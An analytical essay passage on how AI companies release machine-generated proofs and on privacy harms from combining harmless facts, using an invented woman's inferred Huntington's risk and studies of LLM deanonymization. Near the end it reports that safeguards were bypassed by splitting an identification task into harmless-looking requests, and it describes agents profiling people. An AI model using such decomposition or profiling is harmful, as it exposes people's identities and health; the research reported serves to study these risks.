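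5. Mathematics produces understanding and judgment as well as results, and mathematicians choose its direction themselves.

Most of the recommendations apply these values to particular groups. Mathematicians should disclose the tools they use, look for the human sources of a machine's ideas, and never give a machine credit or responsibility. Professional organisations should insist on peer-reviewed publication and might require people to describe a machine's central arguments. Governments should regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing. Companies that work with mathematicians should at least meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other, and should let employees speak openly about company policy. The working group admits that it can only make requests of companies, because mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions.

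Of these proposals, public computing may be the most useful for deciding which questions to pursue. Committees of astronomers allocate time on large public telescopes, and mathematicians could do the same with a public computer. Companies could still pursue whatever they liked, but they would no longer be the only ones able to run ten thousand agents on a problem.

The working group also advises mathematicians to consider whether a small, non-proprietary system would be good enough for their task. If not, it suggests that protecting their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Waiting a year for a result makes little difference to most theorems, but it may seriously harm the mathematician who waits. Suppose one student uses a company's system to solve a problem in a week, while another working on the same problem waits a year for a public system. If hiring committees reward whoever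 finishes first, the second student is at a disadvantage for a choice that benefits all mathematicians. The advice is therefore unlikely to work unless institutions change what they reward. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry call for such changes and suggest that departments begin with their own hiring and reviews.

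### After the Navier–Stokes announcement

On 11 September a group of Fields medallists, winners of the best-known prize in mathematics, published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They were concerned that companies were using open problems to measure their models. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians endorsed the statement within two weeks. Gamburd counts twenty-five medallists in the group, and El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* counts twenty-seven, perhaps because some signed later.

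Open problems used in this way cannot be replaced as exam questions can. Once the Riemann Hypothesis is solved, nobody can set it again. Weinreich says that mathematicians value such problems partly because their difficulty motivates research. A company that solves one to measure its model therefore removes a source of motivation for other people, even if its proof is correct.

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They preferred to form an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and OpenAI agreed. The group is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its nine unpaid members include Gowers, Witten, Vakil and Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president of the IMU. WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) quotes OpenAI's hope of "giving mathematicians a voice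 in how we move forward". El Comercio reports that AGMAI may publish advice the company has not asked for, but will not advise on the pace of OpenAI's internal progress.

Another member, the Fields medallist Hairer (2026), writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that he expects companies to spin whatever the group says and knows they can ignore it. He joined because refusing to talk would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites, and because mathematicians could hardly complain about bad releases if they would not say how to do better. A colleague, Jerome Buzzi, replied below the post that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had cared at all. That may be true, but advice from employees would not have been public, so outsiders could not have compared it with what the companies did.

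AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September, after more than 600 people had replied to a survey. The group begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. It then gives advice for companies that continue. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, she should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it, the company should do the following:

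- search the literature and cite earlier sources of the ideas, even if its model found them independently;
- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper;
- put it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalise the proof as far as possible, and say clearly what remains informal;
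- explain how it chose the problem and, when it releases many results together, how many comparable problems its models failed to solve.

The company should also help pay for efforts to understand the result. Existing non-profits would distribute the money, so that neither the company nor AGMAI could choose which efforts to support.

The count of failures seems especially valuable, because it would reduce the reporting bias that Tao complains about. But if only companies that publish have to meet the conditions AGMAI recommends, a company could avoid them by keeping its results secret. AGMAI tries to prevent this by asking companies to release significant results as soon as possible, but outsiders cannot tell what a company has kept back.

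### Mathematicians who object

A week later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts and said it had been consulting AGMAI. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, replied that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", according to *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express. The association accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's opening request and called the release a demonstration of power, not of scholarship.

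The complaint is more persuasive when it is about how much work OpenAI created for people who had no part in the decision. The lack of a request is not much of an objection by itself, since nobody asked Andrew Wiles to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But Wiles produced one proof and explained it himself, while OpenAI produced several hundred and left the explaining to other people.

The association grew out of responses to Weinreich's essay. He thinks the Leiden Declaration asks too little, because signing is voluntary and signatories can interpret it loosely. He would rather have departments reserve jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI and give more weight to AI-free papers in promotions. He also doubts that the discipline is independent enough to judge AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded First Proof, and some of the money paid for research grants for its referees. The referees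 did not know which system had written each solution, so they were unlikely to favour one company, but they could still have been lenient towards AI in general.

Bachman makes a different criticism in *The Leiden Declaration*. He thinks the declaration states mathematicians' values well but that its recommendations do more to preserve their culture than to protect those values. The distinction is useful, though a rule may protect both. Requiring independent checking clearly protects a value, since anyone can check a proof if its code is public. It is less clear what value is protected by requiring journal publication when hundreds of people have already checked a result.

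*After Leiden*, written by a signatory and published in the Canadian Mathematical Society's CMS Notes, answers that proofs made inside proprietary systems would let companies set the direction of mathematics. It supports the rule that people must be able to check a result without proprietary access. That rule restricts what mathematicians accept but not what companies look for. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code satisfies the rule because anyone can run a checker on the code, even though only OpenAI could run the model that found the proof.

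### Five physicists and a withheld proof

On 26 October OpenAI tried three ways of releasing results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, it published the new mathematics for anyone to explain. It also published the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, but asked a group of experts, including the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis, to write explanations. It gave the Yang–Mills proof to five physicists and let them decide when to release it. OpenAI said it would claim no academic credit for any of these results. The experts would get credit for what they wrote, and would have to make sure that the earlier researchers were credited for their work.

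David Gross led the physicists, and the others were Arthur Jaffe, Douglas, Klebanov and Nekrasov. Jaffe had written the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem with Witten, so the group was well qualified to judge the claim. The Hindustan Times reports that they said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof. AGMAI, of which Witten is a member, called for the proof to be released immediately. The physicists published the Lean code on 10 November but held back the 1,147-page manuscript until later that month, when they gave way to what they called "a good deal of controversy".

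They defended the delay by saying that OpenAI had brought them an important claim they had not expected or asked for, and that they had a responsibility to check it before distributing it. They compared this to the moderation of arXiv, the website where mathematicians and physicists post their papers. A reader of *The Shepherds Release the Flock* replied that moderators do not publish the title and abstract of an extraordinary paper while withholding the paper.

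The reader seems to be right. The physicists could have avoided spreading a mistake if OpenAI had kept quiet until they finished. Once the company announced the result, withholding the proof only prevented other people from finding the mistake. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Woit quotes OpenAI's explanation for the earlier delay, which was that the company had waited for the Lean version because the work was long and complex. But OpenAI finished the Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof on 16 October, ten days before the announcement, so this does not explain why it published neither version on the 26th.

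The manuscript also covered more than pure Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI had announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of the known particles. When Woit could read the manuscript, he objected that its theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. He calls the company's description fraudulent. Whether or not that is fair, he could not check it until the manuscript was no longer secret, and by then newspapers had been reporting OpenAI's claims for a month.

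### When a result counts as established

When Hales submitted the proof of the Kepler conjecture, the editors of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, had to decide how to accept results from machines. They adopted a rule for computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems. The human part of such a proof reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, and referees check this part in the traditional way. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors have guarded against errors, for example by repeating calculations in case the hardware failed. The journal prints the human part and keeps the code and its output online.

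The old rule works well for proofs like those of Hales or of Appel and Haken, in which people devised the strategy and computers did the calculations. It is hard to apply to the proofs of 2026. Alpöge released only code for the Riemann proof, so referees had no human part to read. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper describes a strategy, but a machine wrote it, and nobody at the journal could ask the machine to take responsibility. An editor who followed the rule might have to wait until people like Lei and Ren wrote a human part.

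Weinreich proposes that journals should certify understanding instead. Any mathematician who showed an authoritative understanding of a paper could become one of its co-owners, even years after publication. Some papers might have a few co-owners and others hundreds. He grants that testing understanding would take immense time, since explaining one paper in full can take a whole graduate course. His proposal also separates correctness from understanding, which the *Annals* rule combines, because a paper could be known to be correct and have no co-owners.

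The Clay Mathematics Institute also wants both correctness and understanding. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the institute's own process "deliberately unhurried". Its latest position, in *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dates from 4 December. The institute calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance, but expects an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledges that it wrote its rules when formal verification was much less developed, but stands by their principles, which it says concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

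Under the institute's two-year rule, if a journal published a paper on the Riemann proof in June 2027, nobody could receive the prize before June 2029. Two years is not long for people to understand seventeen million lines of code, though it is a long time to wait for someone to find an error in a proof that several checkers have accepted.

The institute created the prizes partly to encourage people to work on deep problems, so it can reasonably insist that people understand a proof before it pays anyone. But its decision need not bind other mathematicians. Someone who wants to use the Riemann Hypothesis in a paper can cite the formal theorem and say that she has done so. If nobody ever understands the proof, the hypothesis could become a standard tool while the institute keeps withholding the prize.

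## Conclusions that the public or the people concerned may not want drawn

The mathematicians who criticise OpenAI mostly object to how it finds and releases its proofs, and hardly anyone objects to the theorems themselves. But when a machine combines facts about people, it may reach a conclusion that those people would rather nobody drew, however carefully the machine's owner releases it.

Rules about information usually apply to one fact at a time. A hospital must not reveal a patient's diagnosis, while a newspaper may print the winners at the village fair. Such rules can fail when harmless facts together imply a harmful conclusion, because the rules allow each fact to be published.

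### A cello teacher and her greyhound

Ana, who is invented, is 41 and teaches the cello. Anyone can find the following facts online:

1. An anonymous member of a knitting forum says that she teaches the cello in a certain town.
2. The same member has a greyhound with three legs.
3. She has complained several times this year about dropping stitches.
4. The local paper once printed a photograph of Ana, "a cello teacher", with her three-legged greyhound.
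5. An old obituary names Ana as the daughter of Josef, who died at 52 after a long illness.
6. A charity for Huntington's disease thanked Josef's family for a collection at his funeral.

Huntington's is an incurable brain disease that often begins in middle age, sometimes with clumsiness. Each child of a parent with the disease has a one in two chance of inheriting the gene for it. The first, second and fourth facts show that the knitter is almost certainly Ana, and the last two suggest that her father had Huntington's. Suppose he did, and suppose a woman with the gene is three times as likely as one without it to complain of dropping stitches. If we ignore her age, the odds that Ana has the gene rise from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

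Ana's neighbours know about the greyhound and perhaps about Josef, but they don't read the forum. The knitters know about the stitches but not her name. Together, the two groups have distributed knowledge of the facts, like the storekeeper, the factory worker and the toxicologist. The conclusion could be wrong, since Ana may just need new glasses, but an employer who believed it might refuse to hire her. Ana knows how her father died and has decided not to take the genetic test, but she has not connected the stitches with his illness.

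### What language models can work out about people

A patient investigator could work all this out, but few people would go to the trouble. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models can identify people from scattered text without an investigator. To be able to check the results, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent with web access a description of each user. It correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost one to four dollars.

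Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify, because these people had not tried to hide. The researchers also tried the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some details to protect the participants. The agent proposed identities for 11 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of these correct but could not fully verify them.

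In a larger test, a system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With its confidence threshold set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found 45 per cent of the matches. An older method that did not use language models found 0.1 per cent. There are about 88 million possible pairs of profile and account, and a person judging one a second without a break would need nearly three years to check them all. But every profile in this test had a matching account. If most had none, a larger share of the system's answers would probably be wrong, just as most hypotheses that pass a filter are false if few were true to begin with.

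Individually harmless facts can be combined to link a person's comments in different places. In one test, researchers took Reddit users who had discussed films in both a large forum and smaller ones, and treated each user's comments in the two places as if they came from different people. A system then tried to match them using only the films mentioned and the users' opinions of them. At a setting where nine in ten of its answers were right, it matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

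Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues, and that the models mainly reduce the cost. So machines exceed people here in search, not in understanding. Ana was protected because nobody would spend a day investigating her, and that protection is much weaker if a search costs four dollars.

These tests measured only whether a system found the right person or account. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that go on to infer personal attributes from someone's online activity. The agents divide the work, remove contradictions and assemble a detailed profile without human help.

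### From the whole mosaic to a single tile

American judges have had to decide whether many harmless observations can together reveal something the law should protect. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant from a judge before they search. Following someone along a public road traditionally did not count as a search. Under the *mosaic theory*, it can become one if the police do it for long enough. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* explains that one tile in a mosaic reveals little, but all the tiles together form a clear picture. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court gave the example of a woman who visits a gynaecologist and, a few weeks later, a shop that sells baby supplies. An observer learns much more from the two trips together than from either alone.

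*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned up to 127 days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Supreme Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", even when a phone company holds the records. It said that obtaining seven days of records was a search, but did not decide whether obtaining fewer days would be.

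The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant requiring Google to tell them which phones had been near a credit union, and two hours of location records led them to Okello Chatrie. An appeals panel had reasoned that the police had only an "individual trip viewed in isolation", which did not allow the deductions that many trips do (the passage is reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy). The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that even short monitoring can reveal a person's political, religious or sexual associations, and that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much data the police obtain. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

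Stevens & Lee, a law firm, thinks the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice, because courts have no need to add up the records if two hours of them are enough. The decision also bases the legal test on the premises instead of the conclusion. Under the mosaic theory, a judge has to ask how much the police could deduce from everything they collected. After *Chatrie*, she only has to ask whether they took location records from someone's phone, which is much easier to answer before the police have deduced anything.

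This would not help Ana much. The police may need a warrant to learn where her phone has been, but probably not to read a public forum, and the Fourth Amendment does not restrict her employer or her neighbours. The lawyer Michael Dreeben points out in Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* that *Chatrie* also leaves open whether the government may buy equally revealing data from brokers.

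### Secrets assembled from facts that are not secret

Governments have the same problem with their own secrets. In 1978 a federal appeals court compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from "thousands of bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information". President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) accordingly lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal an association or relationship that they do not reveal separately and that meets the usual standards for secrecy.

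Quist, a classification officer at an American nuclear site, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) against classifying a compilation if the compiler has only gathered facts and added nothing of substance. One of his arguments is that releasing an unclassified fact does zero damage to national security, and any number of zeros add up to zero. This seems wrong when facts reveal a danger only together, as the premises of the cough syrup argument do.

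Quist's practical argument is better. If the separate facts are available, an adversary can combine them too, so classifying the compilation achieves little. He concludes that when a compilation reveals a secret, someone should have classified at least one of the key pieces earlier. To avoid this, officials should assume that every reader is an expert who knows everything public on the subject. Few readers could have met that description in 1991, but a machine that searches the whole literature comes closer.

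Quist discusses a case in which the US Army used the remedy. A reporter asked for the Army's ratings of all 168 major combat units. The Army refused, although a single unit's ratings were not classified under its regulation. A court ordered the Army to release the ratings, noting that different people could each ask for one unit's. The Army won on appeal in 1982, but it had already changed its regulation to make each unit's ratings confidential.

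The Army could do this because it still controlled the pieces. Ana cannot withdraw the photograph or the obituary. The 2009 order is limited in the same way, since it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Someone who reaches the same conclusion independently from newspapers falls outside it. (Quist notes that the rules for secrets about nuclear weapons do not contain this limit explicitly, but he thinks it would generally be futile to classify what the government cannot control.)

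### Letting an informed public choose the questions

Suppose a health agency wants to repeat the inference about Ana for all 5,000 people in her valley to find out how common the Huntington's gene is there. The answer could help the agency plan their care, but it could also make insurers and employers wary of anyone from the valley.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2001) argues that an informed public should choose what research to pursue. Which truths are worth finding depends on people's interests, he argues, so scientists have no special authority to set the agenda. In his ideal, *well-ordered science*, people who represent different points of view learn from experts what research might achieve and from each other what people need. They revise their preferences, then agree on priorities and moral limits. Kitcher does not want a simple vote, because uninformed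 voters may choose badly.

Kitcher thinks researchers sometimes have a duty not to investigate a question. If people are already inclined to believe the worst about a disadvantaged group, they may treat weak evidence as proof, and the group will suffer whether or not the belief is true. But he opposes banning such research, because a ban would suggest that officials were hiding an unwelcome truth.

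In the valley, Kitcher's deliberators could refuse to fund the agency's study before anyone had drawn a conclusion. This would work if only a public agency could afford the study, but at four dollars a person it would cost $20,000, which a single insurer could pay. The deliberators would also have no control over a neighbour who is curious only about Ana.

### Judging a conclusion before anyone has drawn it

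Defenders of free inquiry reply that nobody can judge a conclusion before someone has drawn it. The people of the valley might reject a study that would have shown the gene to be rare there. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume that they cannot be wrong about it. Those who forbid a question seem even more presumptuous, since they have not heard the answer. And if everyone affected by a conclusion could veto it, the maker of the cough syrup could stop people from finding out that it was poisonous.

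This is a good reason not to forbid broad kinds of research, whose benefits nobody can predict. A rule against combining papers about diet with papers about disease would have prevented Swanson from suggesting fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome. The argument is weaker in Ana's case, because people can judge a question by its possible answers. She either has the gene or does not, and can decide she would rather not hear which. A doctor can ask a patient whether she wants a test result before anyone has seen it.

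The Supreme Court drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same ignorance. In a passage from *Chatrie* that the law professor Daniel Solove quotes on his blog TeachPrivacy (2026), the Court says that an officer "cannot know the fruits of a given surveillance in advance". For the Court, this is a reason why the need for Fourth Amendment protection cannot depend on what the officer finds. (Solove doubts that asking a judge first helps much, and cites a study in which judges took a median of three minutes to review a warrant application and eventually approved 98 per cent.)

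If the defenders of free inquiry are right, Ana has no right to stop someone from merely reasoning about her. Most defenders accept some limits on publishing a conclusion or acting on it, so she may be able to object at that stage, but the conclusion will already have been drawn.

### The right not to know

The *right not to know* would protect Ana from learning about her own illness, as privacy would protect her from other people learning about it. Most people who have had a parent with Huntington's choose not to be tested for it. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine requires the countries that have joined it to respect people's wishes not to learn about their health. In *The Right Not to Know*, Roberto Andorno (2004) bases the right on autonomy. He thinks that people have to state their wish, because nobody should presume it, and that the right may be overridden if other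 people are at risk of serious harm.

John Harris and Kirsty Keywood object in *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy* (2001) that ignorance cannot serve autonomy, because people need information to make autonomous choices. But someone who, like Ana, has thought about what the test could tell her seems to choose autonomously when she declines it. Her relatives' choices raise a harder problem. If Ana's adult daughter takes the test and has the gene, and nobody in her father's family has had the disease, Ana almost certainly has the gene too. The result concerns both women, and one may want to know it while the other does not.

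Ana can refuse when someone offers to tell her, and a doctor who knows her wishes will respect them. A stranger with a language model doesn't know her wishes. If he asks whether she wants to hear what he has found out about her health, the question itself reveals most of it. An advertising system could reveal it without anyone intending to, by showing her only ads for Huntington's disease clinics.

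It can be hard to avoid learning something even when everyone cooperates. The geneticist James Watson let researchers publish his genome in 2007, except for a gene called APOE, because one version of it raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and he didn't want to know whether he had it. Nyholt, Yu and Visscher (2009), in *On Jim Watson's APOE status*, pointed out that others could infer the missing part from the published DNA on either side of it. The researchers had to remove a much longer stretch, which they could do because, like the Army, they controlled the source.

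### When true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of the many kinds it lists fit Ana's case. People can do harm by drawing attention to facts that were already available. Information can also undermine arrangements that depend on shared ignorance. For example, people buy health insurance together because none of them knows who will fall ill. If everyone could find out, the healthy might leave and the sick might be unable to afford cover. Bostrom classifies these hazards but does not argue for suppressing information as a rule.

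On this approach, whoever has drawn the conclusion decides whether to release it. Lermen and colleagues faced such a decision about their own research. They published their results but withheld the agent and its exact instructions, and they chose not to test the agent on Hacker News or Reddit users who were really anonymous. Publishing may encourage imitators, but it also warns people like Ana that a false name no longer protects them much. Their compromise seems reasonable, especially as others could probably have built something similar.

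A conclusion is harder to withhold when more people can reach it. If twenty people can reach it and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one will is 64 per cent. With a hundred people it is over 99 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, add that the person who acts is likely to be the one most optimistic about the consequences, so the conclusion may be published even if most of the hundred correctly judge that it would do harm.

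The companies that run the models could have them refuse such requests, but a safeguard applied to one request at a time has the same weakness as a rule applied to one fact at a time. Lermen and colleagues report that Li had earlier identified six of 24 interviewed scientists despite a model's safeguards, because each request looked harmless by itself.

### Forbidding people to act on a conclusion

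None of these views gives Ana a way to stop a determined stranger from drawing the conclusion, but the law can still forbid people to act on it. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, which includes a family's medical history. An employer who learns of a relative's illness from a newspaper does not break the law by reading it, but may not refuse to hire someone because of that illness. Such a rule does not depend on keeping any premise secret, so it can still apply when anyone can run the inference.

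However, the act does not cover life insurance. An employer who turns Ana down does not have to say why, so she may never learn that anyone connected her with the knitting forum. The act also does not apply to a stranger who writes to tell her what he has worked out.
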